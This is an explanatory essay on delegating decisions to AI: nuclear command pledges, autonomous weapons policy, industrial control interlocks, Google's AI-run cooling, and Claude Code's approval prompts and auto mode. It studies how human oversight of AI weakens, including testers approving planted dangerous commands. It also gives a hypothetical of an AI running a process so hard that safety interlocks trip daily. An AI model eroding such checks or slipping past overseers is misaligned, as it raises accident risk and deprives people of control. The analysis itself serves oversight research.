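Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made their statement at a meeting in Peru on November 16, 2024. The White House said they had agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never said this before. The statement covers only the decision itself, so a country could leave warning and analysis entirely to AI without breaking it. It also doesn't provide for inspections or exchange of information.

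The UN General Assembly went further on December 1, 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. In it, member states demand human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and urge nuclear states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution isn't legally binding and creates no way to check whether states comply.

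The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear states voted in favour:

| Vote | Nuclear states |
|---|---|
| Against | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Abstained | China, India, Pakistan |

The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

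The nuclear states' explanations of their votes don't suggest that they want to automate launch decisions. In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States complain that the resolution doesn't sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and they repeat their commitment to human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear weapons. This promise covers more of the decision process than the one Biden and Xi made, because it includes the information that reaches the leader.

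*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that Russia said the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first, and that Pakistan objected that the resolution left out some risks and ignored differences between nuclear states. The commentary suggests that nuclear states were wary of the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. They may simply not want other countries to have a say in how they run their nuclear forces.

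India has since clarified its position. In a UN debate on October 19, 2026, its delegate said that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command raises "real questions" (News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026)). The General Assembly's resolution mentions existing commitments by the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom, but none by Russia.

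Perimeter shows how hard such promises are to verify. An inspector could have visited every Soviet missile base and confirmed that the crews had to turn keys, without learning about the rockets that could send launch orders bypassing those crews. The system had been in service for about eight years when the American nuclear expert Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993. Software is easier to hide than rockets, and no government wants foreigners to study the weaknesses of its command system.

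Governments could still make their promises more specific. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Governments might, for instance, promise that no leader will receive an attack warning based on AI analysis alone, and tell each other how their officers check warnings. Such an agreement would address cases where a human makes the decision, as the rules require, but relies on a false alarm. It would still depend on trust, though having to describe its checking procedures in detail may make it harder for a government to operate without any.

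The newest commitment is broader but much vaguer. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He didn't mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would presumably count as a major military action.

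Bessent's account is the main evidence for the understanding. Neither side included it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency as reporting only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is a proposal about AI in general. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI during the same visit, which makes an international inspection system unlikely for now.

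TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how it would be monitored. The two governments would also have to decide which actions are "major" and how much a person must do to be "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A nuclear launch is clearly a major action, but it's much less clear whether the term covers one drone that chooses its own target, or a thousand of them.

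## Autonomy in conventional weapons

Warships have carried guns that can fire without a person's approval since about 1980, so a drone that picks its own target wouldn't be the first weapon to do this. A mistake by such a gun may kill a few people, while a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions. Conventional weapons are therefore a good place to see whether competition loosens human control when leaders think they can tolerate some errors.

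### Defences that fire by themselves

The US Navy's Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for missiles and aircraft heading for the ship, chooses one and shoots at it unless somebody stops it. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second just above the waves may appear over the horizon 25 kilometres away, about 80 seconds before impact. Phalanx can hit it only in roughly the last 1.5 kilometres, which the missile crosses in five seconds. Similar systems on some tanks have even less time to stop rockets.

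Crews have reasons besides speed to accept this. Few harmless objects fly low and fast straight at a warship, so the software can usually tell what is a threat. The gun has a short range, and an officer can switch it off when friendly aircraft come close. Patriot crews had much less of this protection in 2003 because their missiles covered a large area of sky that friendly aircraft were also using.

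Phalanx has still hit the wrong targets. In 1991, the gun on a US frigate fired at decoy strips released by the battleship USS Missouri and hit the battleship. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's gun shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Nobody died in either accident. But 37 sailors died in 1987 when two Iraqi missiles hit the USS Stark, whose crew had left Phalanx on standby. A captain who compared these cases could reasonably conclude that waiting for human approval was more dangerous. In the two-player example, *x* would be low, and the captain would have years of experience to base the estimate on.

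Armed forces have also accepted automatic weapons without such tight limits. A landmine can kill whoever steps on it, even years after it was laid. Most countries have joined a 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty. Their decision suggests that governments that give up an indiscriminate weapon may want it back when they feel threatened.

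### Drones in Ukraine

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by video sent over a radio link. The link is most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind trees or comes near a jammer. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have therefore added software for the end of the flight. The pilot flies the drone to the area and marks a vehicle on the screen. The software then tracks the marked shape from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link breaks.

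Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Going from 15% to 75% cuts the number of drones an army needs for each hit from about seven to between one and two. An army short of drones and trained pilots would find that hard to turn down. The technology has gone well beyond a few experiments. In 2025, the drone-software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

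A person still chooses the target in these attacks, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the US definitions, like the fire-and-forget anti-tank missiles that soldiers have used since the 1990s. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack, even if soldiers beside the vehicle start to surrender.

There is much less evidence of drones that also choose their targets. Saker, a Ukrainian drone maker, told journalists in 2023 that its drones had made a few attacks without an operator. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets itself. Neither source is independent. Investigators who recover a drone's computer from the wreckage may learn what the drone could do, but it is much harder to tell whether software or a person chose the target in a particular attack.

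An army can counter jamming without using autonomy. Both sides also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unreels in flight. Radio jamming can't affect the cable, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, and each drone still needs a pilot. An army with more drones than pilots will therefore want autonomy even where the link works.

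### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, whose office worked on the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

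American diplomats said at the UN in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. This flexibility makes sense for Phalanx, where the useful judgement is about when to switch the gun on, but it also makes the rule hard to break. An official could decide that one order at the start of a mission is an appropriate level of judgement for a swarm of drones.

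The procedural requirements are stricter. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, provided they target objects and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Gallego (2026) lists further safeguards, including limits on where a weapon operates, a way to stop it, and resistance to enemy manipulation. The 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

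The Pentagon describes the directive in stronger terms. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), an official said that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that it maintains in the directive "that a human operator has always been in the loop". This is hard to reconcile with a directive that defines and regulates weapons that fire without further human intervention. The official may have meant that a person always activates the weapon and is responsible for the result. If so, even a Phalanx in automatic mode has a human in the loop, and readers can infer little from the phrase about who chooses what to shoot.

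### The revision ordered in 2026

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force and said that AI contracts should allow any lawful use. On June 5, President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the memorandum also requires a review every year to keep pace with what AI can do.

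The 90 days ran out on September 3. No revised directive had appeared in public by early December, so it isn't clear whether the Pentagon has weakened, strengthened or clarified the requirement for human judgement. The order's aims give some reason to expect faster approvals. Gallego quotes a passage about eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asks how the Pentagon will protect US troops and foreign civilians if it shortens testing. He also worries that an enemy could trick a hastily introduced weapon into killing an ally's citizens, to make the ally expel American forces.

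Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that don't attack their own troops, but that interest gives less protection to civilians in another country. Hegseth also accepted some risk of "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed in his January memo.

Definitions may matter as much as the approval process. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". CSIS wants the definition to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that does the damage. Without that change, a system like Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, wouldn't count as an autonomous weapon.

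Senators from both parties have proposed limits on AI in military operations. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't specify what this judgement would involve. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat who wrote some of the provisions, said that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy could be out of date in six months and that the United States must be able to respond to whatever its adversaries use in battle.

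### Targeting doctrine and the new command

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026) carries Bloomberg's report. The doctrine says that a human in the loop currently starts each action. It envisages a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

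In the terms used for weapons, this would move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and perhaps "out of the loop". The doctrine cites the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI, the reasons that Hendrycks and his co-authors predicted. But the passage comes from a chapter about the future, and it says "may require", so it isn't an order. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, which it says raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

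A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This could be true in 2026 even if the doctrine is right about the future. AI might also help people make better decisions. Targeting specialists told Bloomberg that software could compare a target list with public maps and flag anomalies, which might have saved the school in Minab.

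On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the armed forces' twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Vincent obtained a November 30 memo that calls for a nominated commander by January 7 and initial operations by October 1, 2027 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the legislation the command needs, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (National Law Review, 2026) cautions that the command is still only a concept. The president can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander.

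Press reports in the spring put the Pentagon's 2027 budget request for an existing body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, at about $54.6 billion, compared with roughly $226 million the year before. Hegseth announced the command too late for it to be included in that request, but the Senate's bill would authorise a similar one with its own budget line. Much of the money could go to drones that a person still steers and fires, so the request is stronger evidence that the Pentagon wants uncrewed weapons than that it has decided to let them choose targets. The Army more specifically aims to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028.

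Owen West and Max Strasiser, the two men preparing the command, want evidence to decide which weapons the armed forces buy. They wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine "which systems scale, and which are cut", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about civilian industry also depends on testing systems before trusting them, but combat trials have a particular weakness. An army can usually count the tanks that a drone destroyed, but it's much harder to count the times when a careful person would have held fire.

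The Pentagon is also changing the incentives of the people who approve weapons. A September memo on defences against drones directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and sets a ten-day target for legal reviews once lawyers have the information they need. Officials must sign an explanation whenever they reject a request, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026). Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). The memo doesn't change the rules for using these defences, but it makes refusing a request more trouble for an official. Mistakenly shooting down a drone may do little harm, but the same approach would be riskier for weapons that attack people.

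### Anthropic and the Pentagon

One supplier did refuse to let the military use its AI in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, including on classified networks. In early 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about timing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI wasn't reliable enough to run them. The government objected to a private company setting the limits. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, saying military authority and operational control belong to the president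 and the department, "not a tech company". The Pentagon has also said it didn't intend to use Claude for the two purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

If that is true, the dispute was about who decides how a model is used rather than about a particular weapon. The government had reason to fear that a company could affect an operation the president has ordered by training its model to refuse certain tasks. The company's fear was also reasonable, because a government that can use a model for anything lawful could put it in charge of a weapon even when its makers believe it will make fatal mistakes.

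After talks broke down, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim".

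On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026), the majority accepted that restrictions trained into Claude could make an important system "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

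On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless the court rehears the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

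One company's refusal to supply AI for autonomous weapons can slow delegation only if the customer can't easily find another supplier. Sceptics can point to Anthropic, which gave up a great deal of business to keep its AI out of such weapons. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in billions of dollars. But the government punished Anthropic for refusing, and other companies will have noticed. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February order. It said the agreement kept humans responsible for the use of force, which is a looser condition than a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

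### China, Russia and the UN talks

China says it supports a ban, but it defines the weapons very narrowly. Its papers for UN talks in 2018 and 2022 list five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, operates without human control throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The 2022 paper specifies that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. A drone with an off switch would therefore be acceptable, even if it chose its own human targets and nobody used the switch.

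Russia has argued in its own papers that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep control of autonomous weapons. It opposes a new binding treaty. These papers are evidence of which options the two governments want to keep open, but they are not evidence of what their armies have built.

The talks take place in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons and work by consensus, so any one of the major military powers can block an agreement. The group's mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has described lethal autonomous weapons as "morally repugnant" and called for a binding ban on them. General Assembly resolutions on these weapons pass by large majorities but are not binding. The United States voted for such a resolution in December 2024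 but joined Russia in voting against the next one a year later.

### What this implies for graver systems

Automatic guns such as Phalanx have defended ships for more than 40 years, and no government is known to have let a machine launch nuclear weapons in that time. This is fairly good evidence that officers can delegate one kind of decision without going on to delegate another. The conditions that made Phalanx acceptable mostly don't apply to a nuclear launch. A leader has minutes instead of seconds to decide, submarines that can survive a first strike make it possible to wait, and nobody can confine the damage from a mistake to a small patch of sea.

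The guns do show that people in charge of weapons will not always insist on approving each use of force. Officers let the guns fire without approval when they thought waiting would kill more people than the guns' mistakes would. If leaders keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, it will be because they judge the stakes differently, and that judgement could change if they came to believe that a machine almost never made mistakes.

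Judging a weapon by the harm from a single error can also understate its risk. Suppose an army sends out 10,000 drones, each with a one in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. If the errors are independent, the army should expect about ten wrong attacks and would almost never see more than 25. But if all the drones run the same software, there might instead be a one in 1,000 chance that a faulty update makes all of them attack the wrong target. The average is still ten, but the worst case is 10,000 wrong attacks in one day. Trials of individual drones could easily miss this, and an official who approved the weapon because one mistake would be tolerable would have accepted a much larger risk.

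Conventional weapons can also be used to attack nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled drones into Russia and attacked air bases that house nuclear-capable bombers. It said that drones which lost their signal could continue with the help of AI. People had chosen those targets in advance, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russian doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack on sites that its nuclear forces need to retaliate. A drone told to find and destroy any large radar might not distinguish one that guides air-defence missiles from one that warns Moscow of a nuclear attack. Even if a government left every nuclear decision to people, its autonomous conventional weapons could still choose a target whose destruction forces an enemy leader to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

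## Factories, power plants and software agents

A company that runs a chemical plant can usually refuse to automate without being destroyed, whereas the captain of a warship might not be able to. Automating can make the company more money, but if the software fails, workers can die and the company can lose its licence. Civil industry is therefore a good place to see how much control people hand over when they have a choice.

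### How engineers control a plant

Suppose two chemicals react in a tank and give off heat. A sensor measures the temperature, and a local controller, a small and rugged computer, compares it with a target every second or so and adjusts a cooling valve. Operators in a control room watch many such controllers through supervisory software and can change the targets. Scheduling software plans what the tank will make next week, and office software handles the orders. Engineers often describe these layers with the Purdue model, which numbers them from 0, for sensors and valves, to 5, for the company's business networks.

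Machines took over the second-by-second work decades ago. People mostly choose the targets, design the process and deal with whatever the designers didn't expect.

Dangerous processes also have safety interlocks that work independently of this software. An interlock on the tank would have its own temperature sensor, logic and valve, and would cut off the supply of chemicals if the temperature passed a fixed limit. The tank may also have a relief valve, which has no software and opens when the pressure gets too high. An AI that ran the whole control room could therefore ruin a lot of product, but would have trouble making the tank explode.

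How much an interlock helps depends on how often it has to step in. Suppose engineers test it once a year and it has, on average, one chance in 1,000 of being broken at any moment. If the tank overheats once in ten years, the interlock will fail to stop it about once in 10,000 years. Now suppose an AI raises the tank's output by running it so hot that the interlock has to step in every day. An accident would then follow soon after the interlock broke. If each breakdown lasts half a year on average, until the next test, one chance in 1,000 of being broken means one breakdown, and so about one accident, every 500 years. The AI would have made an accident 20 times as likely without changing the interlock.

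Many modern interlocks are themselves computers. In 2017, attackers got into the safety computers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them. Staff had left a key switch on those computers in the position that allows changes. The owners found out because the safety computers shut the plant down, apparently after the attackers made a mistake. The US government later blamed a Russian state research institute.

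People can also defeat a safety system that is working. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, pumps automatically sent emergency cooling water to the reactor. Operators cut the flow because a misleading instrument made them think there was too much water, and part of the core melted. Shutting down a reactor is an easy decision to delegate to a machine, since a false alarm usually costs only money. Letting a machine restart the reactor or override the shutdown would be much riskier.

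### What operators may delegate

The main recent advice for operators is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, wrote it with eight other agencies, including counterparts in six other countries. It describes a fairly modest use of AI. Models that predict equipment failures typically run in the plant's own systems, at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically run in the business offices. But some local controllers already run small trained models, for example to balance loads or keep a machine in a known safe state.

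The agencies think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, testing new systems away from the live plant first, and making sure the plant can return to ordinary automation or manual control. They would also rather have the plant send data out to an AI than give the AI a permanent connection into the plant. They warn that when an AI directly influences the controls, a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and that operators who rely on AI may forget how to run the equipment by hand.

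All of this is voluntary, and "limit" is weaker than "forbid". Some industrial devices also come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection. CISA and its partners tell operators to demand that suppliers give details of these features and a way to turn them off. An operator who doesn't ask might give an AI control of part of the plant by replacing a worn-out controller.

Nuclear regulators have more power to require human control. In the United States, only licensed operators may work a reactor's controls. In joint principles on AI published in 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators asked developers to consider how much autonomy a system has and what would happen if it failed. The American regulator's 2023 AI plan describes possible uses ranging up to machines making decisions without human intervention. The regulator was preparing to assess such proposals, not approving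 them.

American plants have publicly adopted much more limited uses of AI. In 2024 the Diablo Canyon plant in California announced that it would use a language model to search its technical documents. The model would not control the reactor, but an engineer who trusted an incorrect summary of a maintenance procedure could still make a dangerous mistake.

### Factories without workers

People have long predicted factories without workers. In the 1980s General Motors tried to build a "lights-out" plant in Michigan, meant to be run by robots in the dark. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived*, the robots couldn't tell one car model from another or fit bumpers properly, costs ran far over budget, and GM eventually closed the plant. In 2018 Elon Musk admitted that Tesla had also automated too much.

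About 4.7 million industrial robots were working worldwide in 2024, according to figures from the robot makers' association cited by The Economist. That is 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. The association counted about 542,000 new robots that year, more than half of them in China.

A few plants come much closer to GM's idea. At the Japanese company Fanuc, robots build robots in what *Beyond chatbots*, from the Swiss business school IMD, calls a "dark factory". Press accounts have long said that it can run unattended for up to a month. Somebody still has to bring in parts, take away finished robots and repair what breaks.

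Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, says its smartphone factory in Beijing runs around the clock, has fully automated its key processes, and can make ten million phones a year. People may still do the processes that Xiaomi doesn't count as key. The often-reported rate of one phone per second can't be the factory's normal rate if the annual figure is right, because it would come to more than 31 million phones a year.

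Visitors sometimes find more people in automated factories than popular accounts suggest. Many accounts of a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands mention 128 robots and nine human quality inspectors. A New York Times reporter who visited in 2012 found several dozen workers on each shift, but that was only about a tenth of the number at a sister plant in China.

A factory can run without staff and still be under human control. At Fanuc and Xiaomi, people decide what to make, design the product and can stop the line. The machines carry out decisions that managers made earlier. An AI could have far more authority in a factory full of people if it chose the products, designed the machines and told each worker what to do next. The AI-planned factories in *AI 2027* are an example of this stronger kind of control.

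Removing the workers still matters for safety, because they can notice that something is wrong or refuse to continue. If an AI later took over planning at an unstaffed plant, the plant's owners would have fewer people on site to warn them.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google is a well-documented example of a company handing a physical process to AI. The servers in its data centres give off a lot of heat, which pumps, fans and chillers remove. In 2016 its AI laboratory, DeepMind, introduced a system that recommended settings for this equipment, and operators chose whether to follow them. DeepMind reported that the system cut the cooling bill by 40%.

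Two years later Google let the AI change the settings itself. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the idea came from the operators. Carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether they could have the savings without the work. The AI had a good record, and no rival was threatening them.

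Every five minutes, the new system collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the best one that met its safety limits. It discarded low-confidence actions. It then checked the chosen action against limits that the operators had set, and the data centre's local control system checked it again before acting. If the AI broke a limit, control switched automatically to a neutral state. The operators had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, and they could leave AI mode whenever they liked, with the ordinary rules taking over smoothly.

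Over nine months the energy savings rose from 12% to about 30%. That is less than the 40% from the advisory system, though the two figures may have different baselines. Gamble and Gao say Google kept the AI within a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. This approach worked well, and it is close to the gradual trust that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from industry. It also shows how limits can loosen through a series of reasonable decisions, each based on the success of the previous one.

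MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) quotes the claim that no autonomous industrial control system had operated at this scale before. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working with the air-conditioning manufacturer Trane reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live tests of AI-controlled cooling at two other facilities. Gao co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for data centres and factories.

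Cooling is a relatively safe system to hand over first, because temperatures change over minutes and a server that gets too hot can shut itself down. The same calculation can be applied elsewhere. Suppose AI control saves a site $1.5 million a year and a breakdown would cost $20 million. The AI is worth using if it raises the yearly chance of a breakdown by less than 7.5 percentage points. Several sites together could find out fairly quickly whether the added risk is below that level.

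Suppose a chemical plant could save the same amount, but an accident there would cost $10 billion. The added risk would have to be below about one in 6,700 a year. To show that with 95% confidence from experience alone, operators would need a total of around 20,000 accident-free years across all the plants using the system. Without that record, they would have to rely on interlocks, which they can test, or guess the risk. A company worth $2 billion could accept five times the risk, because it can't lose more than it owns.

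Money is thus a weaker reason than survival for giving AI systems control of the most dangerous processes, as long as operators know how dangerous those processes are. Good interlocks also let an operator delegate a lot without much danger, which makes the interlocks more important and operators more tempted to rely on them.

### Software agents and the approval button

People have delegated control to AI fastest in software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic designed it to ask before each action, but users could turn the questions off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

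Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had switched from approving each step to watching for problems. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, and in 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who interrupts because the agent is slow isn't necessarily checking whether it is safe.

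By the summer, users who still saw the requests were approving 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of sessions with a person present began with the requests switched off. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request partway through a coding task with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

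An automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The humans refused only six that it had let through. Used together, the check and the humans would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits if customers let it work for longer. Simon Willison, an independent developer, finds it easy to believe that the automatic check is better than constant requests for approval. But Willison (2026) points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more confirmation from outsiders. He would prefer to run agents without access to the data and tools that could do harm.

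Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. Many people will now delegate these approvals by leaving a setting unchanged. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Such reviews may work better than the experiment suggests if they are rare. Users rejected only 3% of requests for single actions, but 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Some rejected plans may only have been unhelpful, but people evidently paid more attention to plans than to single actions.

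### Who writes the code

AI companies also let AI write most of their software. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Both companies sell AI, and the figures are their own.

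Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code. Fortune (2026) cites a study in Science which found that AI wrote about 29% of the functions in the programming language Python that Americans posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of about 30% for his company. Both figures are older than Google's, and the shares may well have risen since, but they suggest that AI companies were ahead of everyone else.

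The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of who is in charge. An engineer who decides what a program should do, reads the result and tests it keeps most of the authority, even if AI wrote every line. Keegan reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said engineers approve all of the company's code. But careful review gets harder as the volume of code grows. Anthropic says its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people spend as many hours reading code as before, they spend an eighth as much time on each line.

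### Whether the habit spreads to physical plant

There are good reasons to think engineers will be more careful with a chemical plant than with software. A programmer can usually undo a mistake by restoring yesterday's version of a file, which isn't possible when a tank bursts. Plants also have licences, interlocks and staff who try to anticipate accidents. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions that its customers' agents took, almost half were software work and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude itself made these ratings. One of the riskier groups of actions was moving containers of metallic sodium, which reacts violently with water, around a laboratory. Anthropic couldn't tell which actions were simulated.

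Software and plants are less separate than they look, though, because plant controllers run on software too. Siemens already sells an assistant that helps engineers write code for industrial controllers. CISA and its partners expect more devices to include AI that can change how a plant is controlled, and they advise adding points where a person must step in when an AI is rewriting the control logic. An engineer who has spent a year approving an AI's office work may, out of habit, also approve code that opens a valve.

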